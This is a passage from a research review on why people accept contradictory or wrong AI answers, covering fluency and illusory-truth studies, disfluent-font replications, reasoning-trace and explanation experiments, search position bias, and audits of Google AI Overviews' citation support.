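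Partial matching makes the reader even less likely to do the calculation. The "yes" and the figures both suggest that Brazil has a very large share of the continent's people, which is a good enough fit for a reader who only wants the gist. If the reader also gives the "yes" a lot of weight because it answers the question, the second population figure may fade as the cheeseburger did.

The contradiction in the Olympics answer should be easier to notice. The claim that one city hosted "more times" conflicts with the two Games listed for each city, so the automatic check could detect the conflict as soon as the reader has both in mind, using only counting.

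This account fits one result from Kim and colleagues, who found no significant difference between the time people spent on wrong answers with contradictory explanations and on those with consistent ones. If few people did the division, few would have had a reason to slow down. But the researchers timed the whole question, so a short delay would be easy to miss. Baker and Anderson's students took only about three seconds longer over a contradictory detail.

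A better test would show people the Brazil answer one sentence at a time and give half of them an extra sentence that puts Brazil's share at "about half". If this explanation is right, readers should slow down at that sentence but not at the population figures.

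## Do fluent, confident and detailed answers get checked less?

Readers move on from a sentence once it makes enough sense to them, so they may check a text less closely when it makes sense quickly. AI answers usually feel easy to read and understand, which psychologists call processing fluency. Experiments support part of this idea. Repeating a claim makes people more likely to believe it, and adding an explanation tends to make them more likely to accept an answer. There is much less evidence that easy reading makes people miss contradictions they would otherwise have caught.

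### How ease can pass for truth

*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) sets out the usual theory that people judge a claim by how easy it was to process as well as by its content. They notice the ease but often not its cause. Sometimes the cause is a good reason to believe the claim, because coherent arguments are easier to follow. But clear print also makes a claim easier to read, and it has nothing to do with whether the claim is true.

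Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, add a reason why people naturally mistake ease of processing for truth. Familiar things are easier to process, so readers may take an easy claim to be one they have seen before. If a claim keeps coming up, many people may believe it, which is some evidence that it is true.

*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) tested the theory with coloured text. In the experiment, 229 students read 32 statements that placed a city in a country, such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some were in red or blue, which stand out well on a white screen, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to see. The students judged the clearly visible statements true more often than chance, and the fainter ones true at chance level. The difference was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

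The effect of perceptual fluency on truth judgments may be even smaller. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments on colour contrast. People read high-contrast statements faster, so contrast did make them easier to process, but it didn't affect whether people judged them true. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with published ones, the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought.

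There is much stronger evidence that people rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones, which is called the illusory truth effect. A typical experiment shows people trivia statements they are unlikely to know the truth of, then asks them to rate how true a mixture of those statements and new ones is. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. The average effect was 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would be higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

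The effect of repetition persists when people know the relevant facts and when researchers pay them to be accurate. As in the Moses illusion, people fail to use what they know. The effect doesn't reliably occur with extremely implausible statements. Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, report that repetition also makes people more confident in their judgements of truth, whether or not the statement is true.

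Fluency may not be the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues also describe a rival, the referential theory, which holds that repeating a statement strengthens the links in memory between the things it mentions, so the statement fits better with what the reader already remembers. A second statement about the same things would have this effect only if it had the same meaning. If the theory is right, an answer that keeps mentioning Brazil and South America doesn't become more believable just by repeating those words, but it may by repeating its claim, as the Brazil answer did. However, most of the evidence comes from lists of unrelated statements, and repetition within a single paragraph could work differently.

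### Do hard-to-read fonts make people more careful?

If easy reading makes people careless, difficult reading should make them more careful. Song and Schwarz tested this by asking 32 students how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer and told students to write "can't say" in that case, which was the right response here because the ark was Noah's. Of the 17 students who read the question in black Arial, 15 answered "two", compared with 8 of the 15 who read it in a grey script font.

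A second experiment asked 60 students what swallowed Joshua in the biblical story, although it was Jonah who was swallowed. The share who answered "whale" or "fish" was 47% with an easy-to-read font and 23% with a hard-to-read one.

Students in both experiments also answered an ordinary question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, banks and pocket knives. In the first experiment, the hard font reduced correct answers from 88% to 53%, the same drop as for the wrong answer about Moses. In the second, correct answers fell from 63% to 50%, which could easily be due to chance. The students seem to have trusted their first thought less, whether it was right or wrong. But they didn't start objecting to everything. Nobody in the first experiment answered "can't say" to the question about Switzerland.

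Two later experiments repeated the Moses question with different results. Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024) closely followed the original method online in a preregistered course project, *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*. In *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) handed the question to people waiting for the Fourth of July fireworks in Boston.

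| Experiment | People | Warned about flawed questions? | Answered "two", easy font | Answered "two", hard font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Schwarz | 32 | Yes | 88% | 53% |
| Allen and colleagues | 52 | Yes | 92% | 69% |
| Meyer and colleagues | 539 | No | 69% | 66% |

The warning might explain the difference. People who know that trick questions are coming may use the extra effort of reading a hard font to look for them, while people waiting for fireworks don't know there is anything to find. When the two experiments that included a warning are combined, the figures are 90% for the easy font and 63% for the hard one, a gap of 27 percentage points, compared with three in Boston. If the warning explains the difference, a hard font would do little for most chatbot users, who aren't looking for contradictions.

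But none of the three experiments directly compared warned and unwarned readers, and the two that found a clear effect had very few participants. If one more person in Allen and colleagues' hard-font group had answered "two", the result would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

The broader claim that hard-to-read fonts make people reason better has fared badly. It rests mainly on a 2007 experiment by Alter and colleagues, in which 40 Princeton students answered three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People tend to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who saw the problems in a hard-to-read font got 2.45 right on average, while those who saw a normal font got 1.90.

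Meyer and colleagues combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 people. On average, people solved 1.43 of the three problems with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read font. Only the original experiment found a significant benefit from the hard-to-read font, and it came entirely from one problem, which 4 of 20 students solved with the normal font and 16 of 20 solved with the hard-to-read one. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved that problem, so the original normal-font group had probably done unusually badly by chance.

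In the replications, people spent slightly longer on problems in the hard-to-read font but did no better on them. In the four experiments that recorded time, they typically took 53 seconds with that font and 50 seconds with the normal one. Some of the extra time may have gone into making out the letters rather than thinking more carefully.

Other tests of hard fonts give little reason for optimism:

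- Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, found no benefit for either kind of problem, however good people were with numbers.
- Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017) looked at the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses. Two studies found no reliable benefit from hard fonts. A third, with 732 people, found a smaller framing effect in one classic scenario.
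- *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect* (2025) recounts that several studies failed to find any memory benefit from Sans Forgetica, a font with gaps in its letters that its designers hoped would help people remember what they read.
- *Demotivated, but still attentive* (2025) tested longer texts. A hard font didn't change how often readers' minds wandered or how well they understood the text, but it did make them less motivated.

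The effect of repetition on belief is the most secure of the findings so far. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) describes it as very robust and the results for visual contrast as mixed. Later studies have not supported the claim that hard-to-read fonts help people solve maths problems. The Moses result could still be real for readers told to expect trick questions, but it needs a much larger test.

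### Smooth grammar, confident tone, length and explanations

Colours and fonts are a poor stand-in for the fluency of AI text, which appears in the same font whether it is right or wrong. A typical chatbot answer is grammatical, sounds confident, runs to a paragraph or more and includes an explanation. Because these features usually occur together, it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of another.

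The effect of smooth grammar has the least direct evidence. Song and Schwarz review a fairly close result. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people were more likely to accept a saying as true when it rhymed ("woes unite foes") than when it had the same meaning without the rhyme ("woes unite enemies"). So wording can affect belief even when the content stays the same, but a rhyme is much more noticeable than correct grammar. People may hardly respond to smooth grammar now that nearly every text they read online has it.

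Readers would have no reason to judge the accuracy of AI answers by how well they are written. Palod and colleagues note that false AI output often matches correct output in tone and fluency. Clumsy writing may have been a useful warning about a web page twenty years ago, but a chatbot can make serious errors in well-written English.

A confident tone seems to make people report fewer errors, as Park and colleagues found, though it had no detectable effect on trust in their experiment. Research by Xiong and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues cite, suggests that models can also sound confident when they are wrong. When asked how sure they are, models often express too much confidence, particularly on tasks that need specialist knowledge. Most readers are also least able to catch a mistake on those tasks.

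Length is more clearly linked to missed contradictions. In a study by Glenberg and colleagues, students missed far more contradictions when two introductory paragraphs came first. The extra paragraphs probably made the text more work to read, so readers can miss a contradiction in a long answer even if the answer isn't fluent or persuasive.

Shortening an answer can therefore have two opposing effects on how many contradictions people miss. The results from Glenberg and colleagues suggest that people would miss fewer if an answer were cut from 300 words to 80. But the shorter answer would also be easier to read, so if fluency made people careless, they should miss more.

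### What explanations do to acceptance

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more likely to adopt an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers when those answers come with the model's default explanations.

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation for answers to the science and maths problems in their experiment. One group of 25 people saw only the AI's answer. Four other groups of the same size saw the answer with one of the following:

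- the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1, the model that produced the answers;
- a summary of that trace by another model, which is closer to what companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users;
- a one-sided explanation, written afterwards by a different model, arguing that the answer was right;
- arguments both for and against the answer, also written afterwards.

The table shows how often people accepted right and wrong answers. The last column shows the difference between the two rates, and a larger difference means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

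| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

These figures don't fully support the paper's abstract. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points, but according to the abstract, both reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations made people accept more answers whether or not they were correct. People judged 60.4% of the answers correctly both with the reasoning trace and with the arguments for and against, but the abstract lists only the second format as helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

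The trace led people to accept more right answers but didn't change how often they accepted wrong ones. With the arguments for and against, the increase in right answers accepted was smaller, but people also accepted fewer wrong ones. The arguments are therefore the better choice where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

A similar mismatch appears in Palod and colleagues' findings on false trust, their term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In their introduction, they say that traces and after-the-fact explanations increased false trust significantly compared with showing the answer alone. In their results, however, false trust was highest for the answer alone, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in every other condition. They attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge, which left them little basis for judging an answer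 shown by itself. But participants in every group had limited knowledge, by design.

Any of these differences could be due to chance. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements. If those judgements are independent, the margin of error for a comparison between two groups is about 14 points either way. Acceptance of right answers rose by about that much when they came with a trace or a one-sided explanation, and the differences for wrong answers are all smaller. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests in the main text.

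Prior knowledge of a problem also mattered. People who said they knew the answer judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly without seeing an explanation. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 46.7% correctly without an explanation, which is no better than guessing, but 58.9% with a trace and 56.7% with arguments for and against. Explanations can evidently help somewhat when readers have nothing else to check an answer against. These subgroups are even smaller than the main ones, so the exact figures mean little.

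### Feeling helped by an explanation

After judging each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. These replies are the experiment's closest measure of fluency because they record whether participants felt they understood.

| Explanation | Rated helpful | Accepted the answer when it felt helpful | Accepted the answer when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
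| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 86.7% | 35.6% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 77.3% | 25.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 83.0% | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 59.7% | 50.9% |

People who found a trace helpful nearly always accepted the answer, although half of the answers in the experiment were wrong. They judged 55.8% of the answers correctly. Those who didn't find the trace helpful judged 66.7% correctly, mainly because they rejected more answers.

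This looks like the fluency effect, in which a text that is easy to follow makes its conclusion seem true. But people rated how helpful the trace was after they had judged the answer, so accepting the answer could have led them to rate the trace more highly. Traces that led to wrong answers may also have been harder to follow, in which case finding a trace unhelpful would be a sensible reason to doubt the answer.

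The ratings for the one-sided explanation are harder to defend. A different model wrote it after the answer existed, so it couldn't show how the answer was reached. Yet people rated it helpful for understanding that process more often than any other format, including the answering model's actual trace.

Perhaps an explanation reassures people whatever it contains. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Shymanski and colleagues in which people were as satisfied with explanations that contained no real information as with ones they could act on.

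Lukassen and colleagues used language models, not people, as the judges in their own experiments. The models received forecasts of a household's electricity use and estimated the size of each forecast's error. Written explanations didn't make these estimates more accurate. In a control experiment with uninformative text, adding text raised the models' stated confidence regardless of its content.

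The effect isn't consistent even for models. In the first experiment, the judges' average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.81 when they saw all the underlying data and 3.92 when they saw the same data with an explanation, which was not a significant difference. The control is worth repeating with people, since running it on models can't show how human readers would react.

### Can people follow a reasoning trace?

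A reasoning trace could help readers check an answer if they understood how each step led to the next. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers understand these links, using traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 for 15 simple maths problems.

To find out which sentences in a trace influenced a later one, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept everything else the same and had the model write the later sentence again. If the new version had a clearly different meaning, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. They then showed 80 university graduates 50 of these cases. For each case, participants saw four earlier sentences and chose the one whose removal would change the later sentence. As a hint, they also saw how the changed sentence began.

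Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and people with a background in science or technology did no better than the rest. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

The time people took on a question also had no significant relationship to whether they got it right. They spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, with bonuses for the best scores. Since people chose their own pace, they may have spent longer on the questions they found hardest, which would hide some benefit of taking longer. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that people would understand traces if they read them more slowly.

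One example shows why the test was so difficult. The problem asks how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the choice is which earlier sentence the model's later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." depends on. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step.", although a sensible reader would choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

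The length of a sprint was still in the original question, so deleting the sentence that repeated it made no difference. Deleting the filler changed what the model did next, even though the filler contained no facts about James. Participants scored 20.9% on Qwen-3's traces, which is worse than guessing, and 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's. Scores below chance suggest that participants were choosing sentences that looked relevant but had no influence.

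Levy and colleagues show that people are bad at predicting how a model will continue its text, but not that people can't follow the argument in a trace. The models solved all of these problems correctly, and nobody asked the participants to find a mistake or say how much they trusted the answer. A person could fail this test completely and still notice that a trace gives 60 metres in one line and 80 in another.

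The study limits what a reader can conclude from a contradiction in a trace. The conflicting sentence may have decided the answer or had no influence on it, and reading the trace alone is a poor way to find out which. To check the final answer for contradictions, though, the reader only has to work out whether its statements can all be true.

### Does fluency hide contradictions or raise trust in general?

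Fluency could lead people to accept contradictory answers in two ways. It might make the contradiction harder to notice, or it might make all answers more believable. To tell these apart, an experiment has to vary both fluency and contradiction. If fluency only makes answers more believable in general, it should increase acceptance of consistent and contradictory answers by similar amounts. If it makes contradictions harder to notice, acceptance should rise more for contradictory answers, and fewer readers should report a problem.

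Some experiments have come close to this design:

| Experiment | What made the text easier or harder | What kind of conflict it contained | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Schwarz | Font | Between a question and what people know | Better with the hard font, but a large replication without a warning found no benefit |
| Park and colleagues | Hedged or confident tone | Between sentences, among other errors | Lower with a confident tone, mostly for missing steps |
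| Glenberg and colleagues | Length | Between neighbouring sentences | Lower in longer texts |

None of these studies both varied how easy a text was to read and planted a contradiction in it. Park and colleagues' experiment is the closest to an AI answer, and it modestly supports the idea that style can hide errors. But its confident versions weren't necessarily easier to read. Words like "definitely" may work by suggesting that there is nothing to check, rather than by making the text more fluent.

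In Palod and colleagues' study, a one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and wrong answers by about 4. This counts against a simple version of the general-trust explanation, in which explanations make all answers more believable, because acceptance of right and wrong answers should then have risen by similar amounts. However, the uncertainty is large enough that the true increases could be equal. The study also didn't plant contradictions in the answers, so its results can't settle the matter.

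A third possibility is that a contradiction reduces fluency enough to affect people who never detect it. Readers slow down at a contradictory sentence even when they don't consciously notice the conflict, so the text may feel slightly harder to follow. If people take ease as a sign of truth, that difficulty might lower their trust without their knowing why.

Park and colleagues' results show little sign that errors lower trust among readers who miss them. These readers trusted the system almost as much as readers who saw error-free reasoning. People who miss errors may be more trusting to begin with, which would hide a drop in trust, but any loss of trust among people who miss a contradiction is probably small.

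A direct test would need to measure detection, because acceptance alone is too blunt. Suppose 40% of readers notice a contradiction, and the smoother version of the same answer reduces that to 30%. Suppose also, in line with the earlier calculation for Kim and colleagues' experiment, that 49.3% of people who notice the contradiction adopt the wrong answer anyway, compared with 83.3% of those who miss it. Acceptance would be:

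rougher version: 0.40 × 49.3% + 0.60 × 83.3% = 69.7%

smoother version: 0.30 × 49.3% + 0.70 × 83.3% = 73.1%

When the share of people who catch the contradiction falls from 40% to 30%, acceptance rises by only 3.4 points. To have an 80% chance of finding that rise, researchers would need about 2,800 people to read each version. They would need about 350 to find the fall in detection. They should ask about contradictions only after people have submitted their answers.

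## Does the statement placed first win?

Chatbots usually give the main answer before the figures that might contradict it, so a wrong "yes" has an advantage if people favour whatever comes first. Most of the evidence on order comes from research on search engines. People have a strong tendency to look at and choose the results near the top of a list, whatever their quality, which researchers call position bias. An AI summary placed above the list gets most of people's attention. It is much less clear whether the order of sentences within one answer has the same effect.

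### Why a worse result can get more clicks

Search researchers often describe position bias with the examination model, which splits a click into two steps:

chance of a click = chance that the person looks at that position × chance that the result appeals once seen

The invented numbers below show how a worse result can win.

| | People who look | Find it appealing once seen | Click |
|---|---|---|---|
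| Worse result in first place | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Better result in fourth place | 40% | 50% | 20% |

If the two results changed places, 45% of people would click on the better one and 12% on the worse one. Click counts therefore can't show which result people would prefer if they saw both.

In this simple form of the model, position affects only whether people look at a result. But people may also assume a result is good because the search engine put it first, so the same result would appeal to more people in first place than in second.

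Similarly, a reader of a contradictory answer may stop after the "yes" and never see the population figures, or may read the figures and still give the "yes" more weight because it came first. A shorter answer might help in the first case but would probably do little in the second.

### Swapping results without telling people

To separate the two effects, researchers need to know where people look and to change the order of the results without changing their content. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) did both in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*. They tracked the eyes of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic.

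The first group of 34 students, 29 of whom produced usable recordings, saw Google's real results. They looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first much more often. They may have trusted Google's ranking, or the first result may just have been better most of the time.

For a second group of 22 students, software changed some of the Google results pages before the students saw them. Of the 16 students with usable recordings, six saw the normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole list reversed. None of the students suspected anything. Other people judged how relevant each result looked.

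The table adds together the normal and swapped pages on which a student clicked on just one of the top two results.

| More relevant of the top two | Clicked on the first | Clicked on the second |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 34 | 2 |
| Neither | 20 | 4 |
| The second | 15 | 9 |

When the two results were equally relevant, the first got 20 of the 24 clicks. Even when the second was more relevant, the first got 15 of 24. Joachims and colleagues conclude that students trusted Google to rank the results well, and they call this trust bias.

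Trust may not explain all of it. The researchers argue that position had little effect on where people looked, because they viewed the top two results about equally often. But in the first group, students had looked at the second result before only 57% of their clicks on the first. If the same was true in the second group, about 43% of the clicks on the first result came from people who hadn't yet seen the second. Without those clicks, the first result would still win by about 11 to 4 when the two were equally relevant, but it would only tie, at about 9 to 9, when the second was better. Both looking and trusting seem to matter, but the exact split between them is uncertain because fewer than 22 students produced all these clicks.

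The reversed pages show how strong the combined effect is. With the normal order, the average click was on position 2.66. If students had chosen the same results when the order was reversed, the average on a page of ten would have been 8.34, but it was 4.03. Students looked at more results on the reversed pages, but they clicked less often, and the results they chose were less relevant on average.

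*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reached the same conclusion using the same three kinds of page. Students strongly favoured higher links even when the descriptions were less relevant. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2005 study, so the confirmation isn't fully independent.

*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, a replication by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, tested 25 students in Germany in April 2016 and found only half of the pattern. Position influenced where students looked more than relevance did, but relevance decided what they clicked on. Students spent an average of 37.6 seconds on a reversed results page and 16.5 seconds on a normal one, evidently because they noticed that the top results were poor and kept looking.

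Students may have come to trust Google less in the decade between the studies, but the method could also explain the difference. The German students rated the relevance of all ten results after every task, which probably taught them to pay attention to relevance. They also rated the results after choosing one, and people may rate a result more highly because they picked it. Joachims and colleagues avoided this bias by using separate judges.

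There is therefore better evidence that position affects where people look than that it affects what they trust. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) found that people took longer to find the right result when it was low on the page, and were less likely to find it at all.

### From ranked lists to direct answers

Google has also long answered some questions with a featured snippet, a passage from one web page shown in a box above the results. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022) suggesting that these boxes can lead people to overestimate how trustworthy the information is. In health searches, a distressing snippet may also add to people's anxiety.

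These effects can't be attributed to position alone. A featured snippet comes first, but unlike an ordinary first result, it also has its own box, usually highlights part of the text, and looks like Google's chosen answer.

AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes from several web pages, usually appear in the same prominent place. In *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026), 36 people in Melbourne did ten search tasks, each with a copy of a Google page that had an overview above ten ordinary results. On average, participants looked at the overview for 27.3 seconds and at the ten results combined for 14.8 seconds, although the results contained 2.8 times as many words.

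Allawati and colleagues compared their figures with those from an earlier eye-tracking study by Wu and colleagues, which tested pages with and without a single direct answer at the top.

| Top of the page | Share of looking time on the answer | Share on the first ordinary result |
|---|---|---|
| No direct answer | none shown | 31% |
| One direct answer | 50% | 20% |
| AI Overview | 59% | 9% |

The studies used different people and pages, so their numbers are only roughly comparable. Still, the answer at the top seems to take attention away from the result that used to come first.

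Being at the top of the page doesn't guarantee attention. Allawati and colleagues cite research by Buscher and colleagues in which people looked most at the first ordinary result even when advertisements appeared above it. They suspect their own participants read the overviews partly because the overviews interested them. Nobody in their experiment saw an overview lower on the page, so the results can't show how much of the attention was due to position.

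Looking at an overview for longer didn't mean trusting it more. Of the 33 people who answered a question about trust, 15 trusted the ordinary results more, 12 trusted the overview more, and six saw no difference or gave a mixed answer. Eight mentioned needing to check what the AI had written. One participant trusted the ordinary results more but still found the overview helpful for a quick search.

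### How far people read

A contradiction in the explanation matters only to people who read that far. Participants in Allawati and colleagues' study looked at the overviews for an average of about 170 milliseconds per word. Adults typically take around 250 milliseconds per word to read silently, so many participants probably skimmed or skipped part of the text, though we can't tell from the average which part they skipped.

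An industry study by Kevin Indig and Eric van Buskirk suggests that people often don't reach the end of Google's AI Overviews. According to Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews*, the median person scrolled through only 30% of an overview. PPC Land gives averages of 54% on phones, 29% on desktop computers and 52% for health questions. Scrolling is a crude measure of reading, since someone can read a short overview without scrolling or scroll past text without reading it.

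Google's design also encourages people to stop early by hiding the end of long overviews by default. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) had to program their software to click "Show more" to get the full text. If the main answer is visible but the figures that contradict it are hidden, a user who doesn't click can't notice the contradiction.

### How often people click on a source

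People click on sources even less often than they read to the end. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a search page had an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it had none. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

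These differences don't prove that the summaries reduced clicking, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than for others. In Pew's data, 60% of searches that began with a question word produced a summary, compared with 18% of all searches. Someone with a simple question may not need to visit a website even without a summary.

A randomised experiment provides stronger evidence. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for up to two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest used Google's conversational AI Mode.

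When Google produced an overview for a search, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times when the extension hid it, so the overview reduced clicks by about 38%. People clicked through to no outside website in 72% of searches with the overview and 54% without it. A later summary of the experiment by Agarwal (2026) puts the reduction at 39.8%.

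The effect appeared only when the overview was at the top of the page:

| Place of the overview | Clicks per search, overview shown | Clicks per search, overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Position bias would predict this, but Google decided where each overview went, and it may put overviews lower on the page for questions they answer less well. With the overview hidden, though, people clicked at fairly similar rates on both kinds of search, so the searches may not have been very different. Only an experiment that moved the same overview up and down the page could show whether position was the cause.

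Fewer clicks mean that fewer people see the pages that could expose a mistake. This matters less for contradictions inside an answer, which are visible without a click. People who click less don't necessarily trust the answer blindly, as it may have answered their question well enough. Hiding the overviews made no measurable difference to how satisfied people were with their searches.

### What people would find if they checked

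Several audits have measured how often AI Overviews conflict with other text the user could read. Hu and colleagues ran 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025. Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet on 322 of the results pages. Three people compared the two answers, first in full and then using only the parts Google highlighted.

| Type of conflict | Full answers | Highlighted parts |
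|---|---|---|
| Direct opposites, such as safe and unsafe | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Numbers or times that don't match | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Other mismatches | 11.8% | 14.9% |
| Total | 32.3% | 40.7% |

The totals overstate how often the two answers strictly contradicted each other. "Other mismatches" include pairs in which one answer addresses a different side of the question or mentions a condition that the other leaves out, so both could be true. Direct opposites were rare overall, but they made up 11.1% of the pairs for yes-or-no questions.

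Reading the full text removed some of the apparent conflicts, probably because it added conditions that the highlights left out. Someone who reads only the highlights may see a disagreement that isn't there. A reader who stops after the first box won't notice if the second gives a different number. Hu and colleagues didn't test which answer people would believe.

Xu and colleagues compared AI Overviews with the sources they cited. Between March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 popular searches, collected 7,583 overviews and used a language model to split them into 98,020 separate claims. Another step checked each claim against the full text of the cited pages. About one claim in nine (11.0%) lacked proper support:

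- For 7.0% of claims, the cited pages didn't contain the information.
- Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page. For example, one overview had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, while a source explained that it would only loop around it.
- For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower. Xu and colleagues couldn't check pages on social media and video sites such as Facebook and YouTube. If those pages supported every claim judged unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also changed before the researchers collected the pages, which made accurate claims look wrong. The checking seems reliable, since people agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they reviewed.

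A newer audit found much weaker support for medical answers. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

By contrast, Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims about health. Part of the gap is probably due to the questions, since Xu and colleagues used popular searches while Agnoli and colleagues used detailed medical questions averaging 44 words. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the overview cited, and the two teams used different checking software. Neither figure applies to AI Overviews in general.

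A claim can be true even if its cited source doesn't support it. Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by doctors and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the sources supported the statements. So a reader who clicks on a citation and doesn't find the claim there may learn little about whether the answer is right.

None of these audits measured contradictions within a single answer. Hu and colleagues compared two answers on the same page, while the other two teams compared answers with their sources. An overview can misreport every source and still be consistent. It can also contradict itself by accurately repeating sources that disagree. For example, Xu and colleagues found one cited page that dated the film *Good Grief* to 2023 and another that dated it to 2024, so an overview that repeated both dates would contradict itself.

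### Does order matter inside one answer?

The examination model carries over most easily to the question of who sees the contradiction:

chance of noticing = chance of reading as far as the conflicting detail × chance of noticing the conflict once there

If 60% of readers reach the population figures in the Brazil answer, and half of those notice the contradiction, only 30% of all readers notice it. Putting the figures first would probably increase the share who read them, because readers would reach them before the answer, though some might skip straight to the "yes".

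Trust in the ranking is harder to apply to the sentences in an AI answer. People choose among search results, knowing that Google tries to put the best one first, but they don't choose among an answer's sentences in that way. The "yes" comes first, and the figures come later because they are supposed to support it. Readers may give the "yes" more weight because it responds to the question, wherever it appears.

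Psychologists call an advantage for what comes first a primacy effect. Responses to Frick and Schüler's story about cards and chess hint at one, since people asked about it afterwards usually chose the game they had read about first. But they had about 70 words to get used to the first game before the second appeared, so two neighbouring sentences in a chatbot's answer might not have the same effect.

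The experiments on contradictory AI answers described so far can't show whether the statement placed first wins, because none of them varied the order. The wrong main answer always came first in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and the verdict always came at the end of the reasoning in Park and colleagues' experiment. Comparing the two can't isolate the effect of order, because they differed in too many other ways. The eye-tracking study by Allawati and colleagues doesn't help either, because it treated each overview as a single block and didn't report which sentences people read.

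An experiment could borrow the method of the search studies and show the same sentences in two orders. Half of the participants would see the "yes" before the figures and half would see it after. To rule out that people just stopped reading, the researchers could show one sentence at a time and require everyone to reach the end. If people still accepted the "yes" more often when it came first, order would be affecting how they weigh the statements as well as what they read.

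The last statement could win instead, because what people read last is freshest in memory and can have more influence (a recency effect). The Brazil answer puts its false claim both first and last, opening with "yes" and repeating the claim at the end. Participants who accepted the claim could have been following the first statement, the last one, or the one that most directly answered their question.

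Readers should be most likely to favor the last statement when it reads like a conclusion or a correction. In Jo's car wash example, someone who read only the first line would leave the car at home, but someone who read to the end would probably drive, since the reasoning leads up to that advice.

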